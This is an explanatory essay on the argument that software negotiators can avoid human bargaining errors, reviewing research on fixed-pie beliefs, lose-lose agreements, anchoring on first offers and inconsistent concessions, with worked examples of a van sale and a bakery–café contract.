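# Human error in bargaining and the case for software negotiators

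## The argument for software negotiators and the terms it uses

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which a computer program makes and answers offers on behalf of a person or a firm. Computer scientists call the program an agent and the person or firm its principal. Some agents bargain with other programs and some with people, over anything from the price of a van to the terms on which a household buys electricity. Research on these agents began around 1980. Of the several reasons researchers give for the work, a common one is that people bargain badly and a program need not repeat their mistakes. Judging this argument requires a few terms from bargaining theory, and a single sale can illustrate nearly all of them.

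### One sale

Suppose the owner of a van will take no less than 6,000 for it and a buyer will pay no more than 8,000. These figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. Any price between them, a range called the bargaining zone, leaves both parties better off than no deal. Each party's surplus is the amount they gain over having no deal. At a price of 6,500, the seller's surplus is 500 and the buyer's is 1,500. At 7,500, the seller's is 1,500 and the buyer's is 500. The joint surplus is 2,000 in both cases, because the price only divides it.

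If the two fail to agree, the negotiation ends in impasse, which here wastes the whole 2,000. If the seller had wanted at least 9,000, there would have been no bargaining zone, and impasse would have been the right result.

An agreement is efficient if no change to it would help one side without hurting the other. When price is the only issue, every price in the bargaining zone is efficient. When there are other issues to settle, an agreement can be inefficient. Suppose the seller would save 300 by keeping the van for two more weeks, and the wait would cost the buyer only 100. A deal at 7,000 with immediate handover is then inefficient, because a price of 6,800 with the later date would leave each of them 100 better off.

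Bargainers usually reach a price by making concessions. A concession is a new offer that gives its maker less than that party's previous offer did. A buyer who opens at 5,500 and then offers 6,200 has conceded 700. Neither party knows the other's priorities or reservation value (the worst price it would accept), and both have reason to keep these private. A seller who admits to a limit of 6,000 will be offered little more than that. *Negotiating Agents* (Jonker, Hindriks and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard reason for hiding one's limit, which is that the other side could use it to force a deal at exactly that limit.

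Computer scientists tend to picture bargaining as a search, which makes it look like a job for a computer. *Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) describes every possible agreement as a point in a space with one dimension for each issue, so the van sale has a price dimension and a handover dimension. Each party is willing to accept the points in some region of the space. Each offer proposes a point, and the search stops when the parties find one that lies in both regions, or when the rules end the talks.

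### Three premises

The case from human error rests on three premises:

1. People make systematic errors when they bargain, errors that lean the same way each time and so do not cancel out.
2. Those errors cause poor agreements.
3. Software avoids the errors without adding worse ones.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. A buyer might misread what the seller cares about and still get a good deal, because the seller corrects the mistake in the next offer. A program that never gets impatient might be working from a wrong description of what its principal wants.

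Electronic-commerce research had already made nearly all of the argument in the 1990s. Oliver (1997), in *Artificial Agents Learn Policies for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, cited well-established research in which people bargaining over several issues often settled on inefficient agreements that "leave money on the table". Oliver proposed using simple programs whose strategies improved by a process modelled on evolution, with the promise of more efficient agreements. Bichler (2001), in *Automated Negotiations*, added that human bargaining is slow, sometimes misses the best solution and is "constrained by issues of culture, ego, and pride". Bichler also gave a reason for missed agreements that is unrelated to temperament. Each side holds private information and often gains by misrepresenting it, which makes the best agreement very hard to find, even when programs replace the people.

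Greenwald, Jennings and Stone (2003) made the boldest version of the third premise in *Agents and Markets*, where they wrote that good programming can leave an agent "immune to the flaws of reasoning" that people are known for. Their example comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most people prefer a sure $500 to a 50 percent chance of $1,000. But if they are given $1,000 first, most prefer a 50 percent chance of losing all of it to a sure loss of $500. Both choices offer the same final sums, $500 for certain or even odds of $1,000 and nothing, so the reversal is decent evidence that human choices can be inconsistent. The example involves no second party, though, so it doesn't test the second premise, that such reversals spoil agreements.

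Some researchers built negotiating agents for reasons other than human error. Jennings and colleagues wanted independent programs in a shared system to be able to coordinate, and saw negotiation as the basic means of doing so. They did note that people find it extremely hard to state consistent preferences, which is a problem for software too, since an agent that bargains for a person needs those preferences as input. They also warned that agents built on practical shortcuts often select deals that are worse than the best available.

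Later statements of the case vary widely in strength. Lin and Kraus (2010), in *Automated Negotiations*, proposed that agents could spare people effort, help those with less skill and sometimes take over entirely. Jonker and colleagues called negotiation "a task for which the human mind is but partially equipped" and quoted figures from a textbook by Leigh Thompson: in tests, under 4 percent of managers found a win-win agreement, and people who want the same thing on an issue fail to realise it half the time. These figures measure results, so they cannot separate win-wins missed through a blunder from those missed because two people sensibly guarded their priorities. Jonker and colleagues were designing an assistant to keep track of the possible deals while the person read the context and the emotions. They did not conclude that software should replace the managers, and they claimed that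 agents were superior only where "the negotiation space is well understood".

By 2017 the list of benefits had grown. In *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf*, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) named "better (win-win) deals, and reduction in time, costs, stress and cognitive effort", but conceded that truly autonomous negotiators had rarely been used in practice. The following year, Communications of the ACM illustrated an interview with Tim Baarslag using the line that computers were starting to outperform people at negotiation. Baarslag, who helps run an annual contest for negotiating programs, was more guarded when he told the science writer Bennie Mols that computers now "beat the average human, although probably not yet the expert". In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) still described outcomes better than those of human negotiators as something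 the field had promised.

Oliver complained in 1997 that bargaining was wasteful because both parties could have had more. The claim later became that software could "beat" a human, which suggests a contest in which one party's gain may simply be the other's loss. Evidence for this later claim does not necessarily support Oliver's.

### Reasons that do not depend on human error

The argument from human error often appears alongside two other reasons for automating negotiation, which would apply even if people bargained perfectly: staff time costs money, and some negotiations are too numerous or too fast for any staff to handle. Baarslag and colleagues give the second reason when they describe cases where "the human scale is simply too slow and expensive", such as household devices that keep renegotiating their energy contracts. Pactum's *Companies are Adopting AI for Supplier Negotiations*,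 a sales pitch from a firm that sells negotiation software, combines the two, arguing that large companies hold thousands of small contracts that staff would need months to renegotiate, at a labour cost greater than the gain.

A hypothetical example shows how this differs from the argument about error. Suppose a skilled buyer could save 200 on a supply contract, but only by spending time worth 300. The firm would do better not to negotiate. A program that saves only 120 and costs 5 to run is still worth using, even though it bargains worse than the buyer would. A company's decision to buy negotiation software is therefore weak evidence that its staff bargain badly or that the software bargains well.

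Greenwald and colleagues listed speed and constant attention as advantages separate from sound reasoning. A bidder who is offline when an online auction closes cannot answer a late bid, as a program could, but being offline is not an error in reasoning. Limited search is harder to classify. A traveller choosing among combinations of flights, hotels and hire cars will look at a few dozen and stop, while a program could check them all. The traveller may miss a better package, but looking takes time, so stopping there may have been reasonable.

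### What counts as an error

In testing the first premise, an error is a choice that lowers a negotiator's own expected payoff given what they knew at the time, regardless of how things turned out. Expected payoff is the sum of the values of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

In the van example, suppose the seller can make one final offer and has good grounds for thinking there is an 80 percent chance that the buyer would pay up to 10,000 and a 20 percent chance that the buyer's limit is 8,000. An offer to sell at 7,900 succeeds in both cases and brings a surplus of 1,900. An offer at 9,900 has an 80 percent chance of bringing 3,900, for an expected surplus of 3,120, so the seller asks for 9,900. If the buyer's limit is 8,000, the talks end in impasse and a joint surplus of 2,000 is lost, although nobody made a mistake. If the odds were reversed, the expected surplus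 from asking 9,900 would drop to 780, and asking for it would be an error even if the buyer happened to agree.

Private information can prevent a good deal even when neither bargainer makes a mistake, whether they are people or programs. Showing that people err is therefore harder than showing that they end up with poor deals. A researcher has to know what the bargainer knew and identify a better choice that was available at the time.

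The payoff in the definition also has to be the bargainer's own, and money may be only part of it. Lin and Kraus point out that people dislike unequal outcomes and reciprocate both good and bad treatment. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, neither gets anything. Lin and Kraus cite an experiment in which people refused unfair offers from other people significantly more often than unfair offers from a computer. If the refusals were arithmetic mistakes, it should not have mattered who made the offer. At least some of those people seem to have given up money to reject unfair treatment, so a program that accepted the small share on their behalf would have served them worse, even though it earned them more money.

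Many people avoid negotiating altogether out of fear or lack of skill, according to Baarslag and colleagues. A buyer who pays the asking price to escape an unpleasant half hour may have spent the money well. Avoidance looks more like an error if the buyer greatly overestimates how unpleasant negotiating would be, but it is hard for an observer to tell the two cases apart.

### Four yardsticks and three comparisons

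Whether a program negotiates better than a person depends on the measure. Lin and Kraus defined a proficient agent as one that gets the best possible agreement for itself, but they also listed several rival standards and declined to choose among them. Most of the research uses one or more of four measures: a party's own surplus, the joint surplus, the agreement rate (the share of negotiations that end in a deal) and the parties' satisfaction. The van sale shows how the first two can differ.

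| Result | Seller's surplus | Buyer's surplus | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at 7,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Sale at 7,900 | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Sale at 8,300 | 2,300 | −300 | 2,000 |
| Impasse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that raises the price from 7,000 to 7,900 nearly doubles its principal's surplus but leaves the joint surplus unchanged. The sale at 8,300 is a money-losing deal for the buyer, meaning one worse than the buyer's reservation value, yet it produces the same joint surplus as a sale at any other price. It also counts as a success on agreement rate, a measure on which a negotiator that accepted every offer would score perfectly.

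Satisfaction needs its own measure because people also care about how they reached a deal. Baarslag and colleagues mention the Subjective Value Inventory, developed by Jared Curhan, as a source for the many things people consider besides the final terms. Satisfaction can conflict with own surplus. Baarslag told Mols that some of the programs that had bargained with people in the 2017 contest were nice and made bad deals, while others won and behaved very unpleasantly.

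Researchers also differ in whether they pair people with people, software with people, or software with software. Pairs of people provide the baseline, which depends on who those people are, since a program that outscores students may still lose to professional buyers. Oliver (1996), in *A Machine-Learning Approach to Automated Negotiation and Prospects for Electronic Commerce*, judged trained programs by their joint outcomes, by how close they came to efficient agreements, and by how closely their results resembled those of human negotiations. The last measure is questionable if people bargain badly.

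A program that wins against one opponent may fail against another. Suppose a program insists on a surplus of 1,500 on whichever side of the van sale it takes. As seller it will not go below 7,500, and as buyer it will not go above 6,500. Against people who would rather give way than lose the deal, it gets 1,500 every time, whereas two people might have split the surplus at 1,000 each. If both sides use the program, every negotiation ends in impasse. The first firm to adopt it therefore does well, but the gain disappears once its trading partners adopt it too.

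Conversely, programs that reach agreement easily with each other can do worse against people. Two agents that concede at the same rate will agree on a price near 7,000, but human buyers who notice the pattern can hold their offer and let the price come down. Lin and Kraus describe two experiments with a similar result. When programs bargained with each other, those in the buyer's role usually outscored human buyers who had bargained with human sellers. When people took the buyer's role against the programs, they did somewhat better than the program buyers had. The experimenters attributed this to the people forcing the programs to concede more than the people did.

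## Missed trades between issues

When only price is left to settle, the buyer loses whatever the seller gains. Many people assume the same is true of negotiations over several issues, where it is often false. Researchers call this the fixed-pie error. Bazerman (2003), in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, describes asking executives why they had missed good trades in a simulated negotiation. They answered that they hadn't known any were possible.

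### Two issues weighted 80 and 20

Suppose a bakery and a café still have to settle the payment date and delivery time in a supply contract. The café can pay at any point from delivery, which the bakery prefers, to 60 days later, which the café prefers. The bread can arrive at any time from 5 a.m., the café's preference, to 9 a.m., the bakery's. The bakery is short of cash, so its preferred payment date is worth 80 points to it and its preferred delivery time only 20. The café opens early, so its preferred delivery time is worth 80 points to it and its preferred payment date only 20. Meeting halfway on an issue earns each side half its points for that issue. If they reach no deal, both sides get zero.

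| Contract | Bakery | Café | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after 30 days, deliver at 7 a.m. | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Pay on delivery, deliver at 5 a.m. | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Pay after 30 days, deliver at 5 a.m. | 40 | 90 | 130 |

Splitting both issues evenly gives each side 50 points: 40 on the issue it cares more about and 10 on the other. If each side instead gives up the issue it cares less about, both get 80.

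Suppose the baker assumes that the café also puts 80 points on payment and 20 on delivery. Every possible contract then seems to be worth 100 points in total, so the baker sees no reason to look for a better one. The good trade seems to give the bakery 80 points and the café 20, which the café would surely turn down. Splitting both issues seems fair and the best the two can do.

The café's owner could still rescue the deal by proposing the trade, so losing those 60 points usually takes two mistaken people, or one mistaken and one secretive. But an owner who knows the bakery's priorities may prefer to use that knowledge to benefit only the café. The contract in the last row gives the café 90 points and the bakery 40, which is efficient but leaves the bakery worse off than the wasteful split would have.

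### Who makes the error and who gets over it

Experimenters give each participant a private sheet showing how many points each outcome is worth, let the pair negotiate, and then ask each to guess what is on the other's sheet. HuffPost describes a version about labour talks, in which a favourable number of vacation days might be worth 200 points to the union and a favourable number of training days 400. Participants generally assumed that their rival cared just as much about the same issues and wanted the opposite outcome on each.

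Asking negotiators to guess the other side's priorities has an advantage over counting bad deals. A bad deal can happen because negotiators kept quiet about their own priorities, which may have been sensible. They have little reason to mislead the experimenter afterwards, so a wrong guess is decent evidence of a wrong belief.

Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, ran two of the founding studies, comparing how accurately people judged the other side's interests with how well they did. Most participants expected the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Those who learned otherwise mostly did so within the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. In a companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990), they concluded that the key was to overturn this mistaken belief early. They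 had participants think aloud, and after five minutes the perceptions of the biased negotiators already differed from those of the accurate ones in six ways.

A person who has mostly haggled over prices has some reason to expect a fixed pie. Bazerman says that only a small percentage of negotiations are of that kind, but he gives no figures, and the experiments can't show how common they are because experimenters deliberately build trades into the tasks. So it may be quite reasonable to start with this assumption, but it is harder to defend keeping it when the other side's behaviour suggests otherwise.

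People may keep it partly because they judge offers by who made them. Bazerman recounts a 1990 study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people to assess an arms-reduction proposal. When the interviewer attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, 56 percent thought it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union and 16 percent thought it favoured the United States. When the interviewer implied that President Reagan had proposed the same terms, each figure was 27 percent, and the largest group thought both sides would benefit equally.

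Some of that shift is sensible, because leaders rarely propose terms that hurt their own country. The fixed-pie error is to conclude that whatever is good for them must be bad for us. Congressman Floyd Spence made this error when he reasoned that the Russians would accept a nuclear treaty only if it served them, and that such a treaty could not serve the United States. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, point out that this creates a trap, because refusing to concede leads to impasse, but the other side discounts any concession it gets.

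### Agreements that both sides like less

Sometimes there is nothing to trade because both parties want the same thing. Suppose the bakery and the café both want a two-year contract. If each assumes that the other wants a short one, they may compromise on one year, which leaves both worse off. O'Reilly's *Most Common Pie-Expanding Errors* gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis, when the Americans did not know that the Soviet Union, like them, wanted to restrain Cuba from provocative behaviour.

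In *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, Thompson and Hrebec (1996) pooled 32 experiments and found that such agreements were pervasive. They used the term "lose-lose effect" for cases where a negotiator misjudges the other person's interests and the two reach a deal that fails to serve the interests they share. Thompson and Hastie had found that failing to see shared interests was unrelated to failing to see possible trades, so a negotiator can be good at spotting a trade and still miss a shared interest.

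Bazerman reports an eight-issue exercise of Thompson's in which the two sides had the same preference on two of the issues. In 39 percent of pairs, the negotiators failed to settle on their shared favourite for at least one of the two, so the failure rate for a single issue was between about 20 and 39 percent. Jonker and colleagues quoted a higher textbook figure, that people who want the same thing fail to realise it half the time. If the two figures are comparable, a fair number of pairs settle on their shared favourite without realising that they both want it. Bazerman similarly reports that people who settled on the shared favourite often thought they had beaten the other side, a mistake that lost them no points, at least on that issue.

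Thompson and Hrebec note that people sometimes settle for the worse option even when they realise that their interests match. Bluffing could produce this result. A café that knows both sides want a two-year deal might pretend to prefer one year, hoping that the bakery will offer something in return for the "concession", and then end up held to the shorter term. Correcting false beliefs would not help in this case, because the café already knows what both sides want.

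### Whether the information was there

A wrong belief is strictly an error only if the negotiator could have known better. *"Fixed pie" a la mode* (1995) separates two explanations that researchers had offered for poor deals. Either people reason correctly from incomplete or faulty information, or they misread good information. In the first case, the remedy is to get the other side to reveal more. In the second, a negotiator who interpreted the same conversation more carefully would have made a better deal.

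*Assessing Common Errors Students Make When Negotiating* (Johnson, Roediger and colleagues, 2019) compared people's estimates of a negotiating partner's priorities with a program's. In the study, 477 Americans each spent ten minutes dividing seven gold bars, five iron bars, and five shipments each of spices and bananas with a software agent. Gold was worth 4 points a bar to both sides, and spices 2 points a shipment. Iron was worth 3 points a bar to the person and 1 to the agent, and bananas the reverse. Afterwards, the participants ranked what they thought the agent's priorities had been. A simple program then estimated those priorities from the offers and statements in the same negotiation.

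People who ranked the agent's priorities more accurately reached higher joint scores, with a correlation of 0.445 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation with their own scores was 0.295. When the researchers sorted participants into thirds by accuracy, the best third matched the program and the other two did much worse. The program had the same material, so its better result shows that those two groups failed to use information they had. Sorting by accuracy guarantees that the lower groups will look poor, but not that a program could do better.

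The correlations are weaker evidence about cause because participants gave their rankings after the deal. Some may have worked out the priorities from a good agreement, rather than reaching a good agreement because they knew the priorities. The amount at stake was also smaller than in the bakery example. Giving all the iron to the person and all the bananas to the agent yields 68 joint points, while dividing both roughly evenly yields about 58, so a pair who split everything could have earned at most about a sixth more.

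### What reduces the error

An experiment by Pietroni and colleagues (2008) provides better evidence that fixed-pie beliefs cause missed trades, because it changed the beliefs and observed the effect on bargaining. Participants negotiated over two issues with a simulated counterpart. In one condition, the counterpart expressed happiness about the issue that mattered most to the participant and anger about the one that mattered least. This suggested, correctly or not, that the counterpart cared most about the participant's minor issue. Participants' fixed-pie beliefs weakened and they did more to seek a trade. When the emotions were reversed, the beliefs grew stronger and participants did less to seek one.

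Caring about the other side's result can also help, but only if negotiators resist yielding. De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon combined 28 studies that compared people who wanted both sides to do well with people who cared only about themselves. The first group argued less, solved more problems and reached higher joint outcomes when their resistance to yielding was high or the study left it unspecified. They had no such advantage when their resistance was low.

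The bakery example suggests why. Two people who give way easily will settle for 50 points each and stop there. If both insist on at least 70, an even split is not enough, and because each also wants the other to do well, neither will simply demand both issues. They have to keep looking until they find a trade. An agent that concedes whenever its counterpart seems unhappy would be pleasant to deal with, but it would miss the trade.

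The form of an offer also matters. If the bakery and café haggle over delivery alone, each learns only that the other prefers a different hour. An offer covering both issues shows what a party will give up on one to get its way on the other. *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) pooled 42 samples, with 1,728 pairs or groups of negotiators. Joint gains had a correlation of 0.31 with frequent use of multi-issue offers and −0.23 with frequent use of single-issue offers. The correlation for multi-issue offers remained after the researchers took account of how openly people had shared information.

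A pair who have already spotted a trade will naturally propose it as a package, so some of that correlation may exist because finding trades leads to package offers. The effect was also close to zero among MBA students, at 0.09, although that estimate rests on only seven samples. Older experiments made people bargain either in packages or one issue at a time, and those who used packages did better. But people who must close each issue before opening the next have almost no way to trade between them, so those experiments provide little evidence on whether packages help people understand each other.

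Yao and colleagues also found that, among 96 Chinese senior managers, those who trusted their counterpart less used multi-issue offers more. This makes sense because a package reveals something about priorities without stating them outright. Bazerman recommends going further and making several offers at once that are all equally good for oneself. The bakery could offer payment after 15 days with delivery at 5 a.m., or payment after 30 days with delivery at 9 a.m. Both are worth 60 to the bakery, but the first is worth 85 to the café and the second only 10, and the café's reaction will make the difference obvious. A program can easily generate such offers if it has a correct score sheet for its own side.

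Ignorance of the other side's scores may not be the only reason people miss trades, since showing them those scores did not clearly help in one small study. In *Effect of Awareness of Other Side's Gain on Negotiation Outcome, Emotion, Argument* (Güngör, Çakan and colleagues, 2021), 24 students negotiated the details of a holiday twice, with four issues and 320 possible deals. In one round they saw only their own score for each offer, and in the other they saw both. The joint total was higher with both scores visible for six of the twelve pairs (50 percent) and lower for four (33 percent), a difference that could easily be luck. Individual scores did not differ significantly. More of the students bargained competitively when they could see the other side's gain, and they made six threats instead of three.

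The experiment is too small to prove that the information is useless, but it gives no sign of a cure. People may use a view of the other side's score to find a trade, or to check that the other side isn't getting more than they are. (Some language models also know the other side's priorities and fail to use them.)

*Team negotiation* (Thompson, Peterson and Brodt, 1996) found that joint profit rose when at least one side was a team, because teams exchanged more information and judged the other side's interests more accurately. Both teams and individuals expected the team to do better than a lone opponent, but the results did not support this. *The "fixed" pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations* (Kern, Brett and colleagues, 2020) found that people arrived at negotiations with weaker fixed-pie beliefs when there were more than two parties. The error therefore depends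 partly on the setting, and a failure rate from two-person exercises may not apply to other kinds of bargaining.

### Reasons to keep an inefficient deal

So far, this section has used the experimenter's points to judge which agreements are wasteful. Kersten and Noronha (1998) objected in *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises* that rational people can reach a deal that looks inefficient on such a scale, and can be right to turn down an improvement.

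A stylised pay negotiation, partly based on conversations with a trade union negotiator, illustrates this. The two issues are the salary and the number of widgets workers must make before they earn a bonus. After both sides have made their opening offers, an analyst advises the union to make its first concession with a package that is likely to be close to efficient. The union's senior negotiator chooses a different package, worth the same to the union, because it is a visible concession and leaves room for later offers that help management without making the union worse off. The sides eventually settle on a salary of $4,700 and 3,300 widgets.

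The analyst then finds contracts that should be better for both sides. The managers reply that the analyst's figure for how they trade salary against widgets is an average across their team, and that nobody could give an exact one. When asked to rank the options, they place one alternative clearly above the signed deal, but both sides still keep the signed deal.

Kersten and Noronha gave several reasons why this might be rational. Executives' time is expensive, and both sides have other problems to solve. Reopening the talks could endanger what they have already won. The scores may be slightly wrong, and a small change in a party's priorities can turn an efficient deal into an inefficient one.

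Data from Inspire, a web-based system for negotiating anonymously, suggest that people often decline to improve inefficient agreements. Kersten and Mallory (1998), in *Rational Inefficient Compromises in Negotiation*, reported on more than 1,000 users. About 59 percent reached an agreement, and 46 percent of those agreements were efficient. The system showed users with inefficient agreements up to five efficient alternatives and invited them to continue negotiating, but only 18 percent wanted to. About 44 percent of the users who reached an agreement therefore had an inefficient one and declined the chance to improve it.

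Kersten and Mallory argued that people may discover what they care about only during the talks. A woman who wants to be compassionate might not mention this when an analyst asks beforehand about her priorities, because there is nobody yet to be compassionate towards. Once she meets her counterpart, she may accept terms that count as a mistake on her score sheet, though people who know her well would find it stranger if she refused them.

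Proponents of this defence saw a difficulty with it. Kersten and Noronha accepted that rational people will always reach efficient agreements if one counts everything they care about. Kersten and Mallory noted that one can then make any deal look efficient by adding the negotiator's explanation to the list of issues after the fact. If every bad deal has a hidden justification, no experiment could show that a negotiator made an error, so the defence needs independent support in each case.

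People who turn down an improvement can have fairly good reasons. They have finished a task and may want to leave, and a few extra points in an exercise are worth little. The Inspire alternatives were also improvements only according to the system's estimate of each user's priorities. Bazerman describes a procedure, recommended by the negotiation analyst Howard Raiffa, in which a third party looks for a better contract and either side can veto it and keep the original. This removes the risk of losing the first deal, but it takes time, and the estimates of each side's priorities may still be wrong.

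The defence also applies to figures that only count efficient deals. Kersten and Noronha cite an experiment in which only 10 percent of 90 pairs reached one. By this measure, a pair who fell one point short counts as a failure, just like a pair who wasted half the available surplus. For people with other uses for their time, stopping one point short may be the right choice.

Appealing to what bargainers value is a much weaker defense when they misjudge the other side's priorities, because a wrong guess about someone else's score sheet is wrong whatever the guesser values. The effort of finding out doesn't seem to justify the mistake either, since the successful learners in Thompson and Hastie's studies mostly managed it within minutes, and many of Johnson and colleagues' participants missed information that was already in front of them. A taste for fairness also doesn't explain why two people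 who want the same thing would both accept less of it.

Pietroni and colleagues' experiment is also a problem for the defence. If people split each issue because they like splitting, a hint about the counterpart's priorities shouldn't make them look for trades, but it did. Some of the waste in these experiments therefore seems to come from error, although the percentages of inefficient deals can't show how much. Where the waste has other causes, a program that maximised the same scores would override whatever good reasons people had for stopping.

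## Opening offers and inconsistent concessions

Besides holding mistaken beliefs about the other side, as in the fixed-pie error, bargainers can make mistakes in their offers, even when price is the only issue and there is no trade to miss. A consistent bargainer would set a target and a limit, then change an offer only for reasons related to the deal's value. Many people depart from such a plan almost as soon as they hear the first number.

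### The first number

Suppose the seller of the van opens at 9,000 and the buyer answers with 7,000. If the seller had opened at 7,500, the same buyer might have answered with 6,200. The van and the buyer's reservation value of 8,000 are the same in both cases. Psychologists call this anchoring, the pull of a first number on later judgements and offers.

*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments on the effect of making the first offer, covering both face-to-face and email bargaining. The party that made the first offer, whether buyer or seller, got the better result, and first offers strongly predicted final prices. But the advantage disappeared when the recipient focused on information inconsistent with the offer, such as the other side's alternatives to a deal, the other side's reservation value, or the recipient's own target.

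Because this remedy worked, at least some of the people in these experiments seem to have made an error by giving the first number more weight than it deserved. An opening offer can be real evidence, and a buyer who knows little about vans may reasonably bid more after seeing an asking price of 9,000. But a reminder of the buyer's own target doesn't make the asking price any less informative, so it shouldn't have wiped out the effect if buyers were only learning from the price.

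The wording of an opening proposal also affects the outcome. *Open to offers, but resisting requests* describes five experiments that compared opening proposals framed as offers with proposals framed as requests. A seller can offer a van for 9,000 or request 9,000 for the van. The deal is identical, so a buyer has no obvious reason to treat the two proposals differently. Yet opening with an offer brought the usual advantage of going first, while opening with a request, which draws attention to what the other person must give up, removed that advantage and sometimes reversed it.

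### How much an ambitious opening is worth

*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. People who made the first offer did 0.42 standard deviations better than people who made the second. If results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen first mover would do better than a randomly chosen second mover about 62 percent of the time. Ambitious openings beat moderate ones by 1.14 standard deviations, or about 79 percent of the time by the same calculation. The size of the first offer had a correlation of 0.62 with the value of the final agreement to the person who made the offer.

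However, the advantage of going first may not be real. Journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones, so Petrowsky and colleagues ran seven checks for this bias. Four of them produced a corrected figure for the first-mover advantage, which was 0.32 in one case and close to zero in the other three. The advantage of an ambitious opening over a moderate one shrank to 0.56 or 0.32, depending on the method. The correlation between first offers and agreements held up better, but it may not be entirely causal, because a person bold enough to open high may also be slow to concede.

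Price only divides the joint surplus, so even a large anchoring effect on price doesn't reduce the two sides' combined gain unless the opening offer also causes impasses. Ambitious openings seem to cause more impasses. Petrowsky and colleagues estimate this effect at 0.42 standard deviations, though from only seven studies. People who received ambitious offers were also less satisfied, by 0.40 standard deviations.

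Suppose a moderate opening for the van leads to a sale at 7,000 nine times in ten, and an ambitious one leads to a sale at 7,500 six times in ten. The seller's expected surplus is 900 either way, but the ambitious opening reduces the buyer's from 900 to 300 and the expected joint surplus from 1,800 to 1,200. A seller who looked only at completed sales would think the ambitious opening was clearly better. Researchers have often made a similar mistake by leaving impasses out of their results.

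Petrowsky and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own. In one, 1,052 Americans played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. A scripted seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million and refused every lower counteroffer. The exchange ended when the buyer met the price or had made four counteroffers. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers, and also made buyers expect an impasse and think worse of the relationship. But buyers facing a price of $21 million had no reason to offer more than that, so part of the difference in counteroffers comes from this cap rather than from anchoring.

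The buyers' explanations also didn't fit psychologists' usual theory that a high price works by making people think of an item's good points. Buyers who faced higher opening prices reported thinking of those points less. They were angrier and found the seller less pleasant, but saw the seller as more powerful. Some may have raised their bids because they inferred, rightly or wrongly, that the seller had other buyers waiting, rather than because the number itself biased their judgment.

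In the other experiment, 1,069 people negotiated several issues in the purchase of a café, and the opening offer had a smaller effect on their counteroffers. Similarly, in the pooled studies, first offers had an average effect on agreement value of 1.17 standard deviations with one issue and 0.71 with three or more. When there are several issues, going first can also reveal that both sides want the same thing on one of them. The other side can then pretend otherwise, as the café might over the two-year contract. This has happened in experiments, but not often enough in the pooled results to make going first a disadvantage on average.

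### What makes a step inconsistent

After the opening, each new offer is a step from the same person's previous one. A step is inconsistent if nothing new justifies it and it does any of the following:

- It reverses an earlier step, as when a buyer who has offered 6,200 goes back to 6,000.
- It costs its maker something without helping the other side.
- It responds to something unrelated to the value of the deal, such as a liking for round numbers.

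The condition about new information matters because a buyer who has just found a cheaper van nearby has a good reason to go back to 6,000.

When a negotiation covers several issues, a new offer that is worse for the person making it isn't necessarily better for the other side, as it would be with a single issue. *A Classification of Bargaining Steps and their Impact on Negotiation Outcomes* (Filzmoser and Vetschera, 2008) therefore looks at each issue separately and sorts steps, the changes from one offer to the next, into four types. A step is a concession if u<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>k,t−1</sub>) ≥ u<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>k,t</sub>) on every issue, with a strict drop on at least one, where u<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>k,t</sub>) is the value to the bargainer of the terms for issue k in offer t. A demand raises the value of at least one issue and lowers none. Insistence leaves the value of every issue unchanged,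 and a trade-off lowers the value of at least one issue while raising another.

The bakery and café from the previous section illustrate all four. Suppose the baker has proposed payment after 15 days and delivery at 7 a.m., an offer worth 70 points to the bakery and 45 to the café. The table shows some possible next offers.

| Baker's next offer | Type of step | Bakery | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after 15 days, deliver at 7 a.m. | Insistence | 70 | 45 |
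| Pay after 15 days, deliver at 6 a.m. | Concession | 65 | 65 |
| Pay after 15 days, deliver at 8 a.m. | Demand | 75 | 25 |
| Pay on delivery, deliver at 6 a.m. | Trade-off | 85 | 60 |
| Pay after 30 days, deliver at 8 a.m. | Trade-off | 55 | 30 |

The last two offers each give something on one issue and take something on the other. Paying on delivery and delivering at 6 a.m. leaves both sides 15 points better off than before, while paying after 30 days and delivering at 8 a.m. leaves both 15 points worse off. A baker who made the last offer would give up 20 points on payment and take back only 5 on delivery, and so might feel generous and then be annoyed when the café was ungrateful. Filzmoser and Vetschera's types depend only on the preferences of the person making the offer, so distinguishing the good trade-off from the bad one also requires the other side's score sheet.

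### Checking people's offers by computer

In *Experiments in Human Multi-Issue Negotiation*, Bosse, Jonker and Treur (2004) asked 74 people to negotiate in pairs over second-hand cars, with several issues to settle, and built a program to analyse the results. The program takes a record of the bids, both sides' private preferences and a list of formal properties, and checks whether each property holds. One simple property is that bidders take turns. More demanding properties concern whether the bids move towards deals that are better for both sides.

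The bids did not consistently improve for both parties from one to the next, although a weaker pattern of improvement appeared over longer stretches. Bosse and colleagues also found that people had trouble guessing which deals were efficient, with no room left for improvement, and that this made it hard for them to accept a proposal.

The program checked finished negotiations using both sides' preferences, while each bargainer knew only one side's. A step that looks wasteful on both score sheets may therefore have been the best guess available to the bargainer rather than an error. Software that negotiates also has to estimate what the other side wants, and it will take similar steps if its estimate is wrong.

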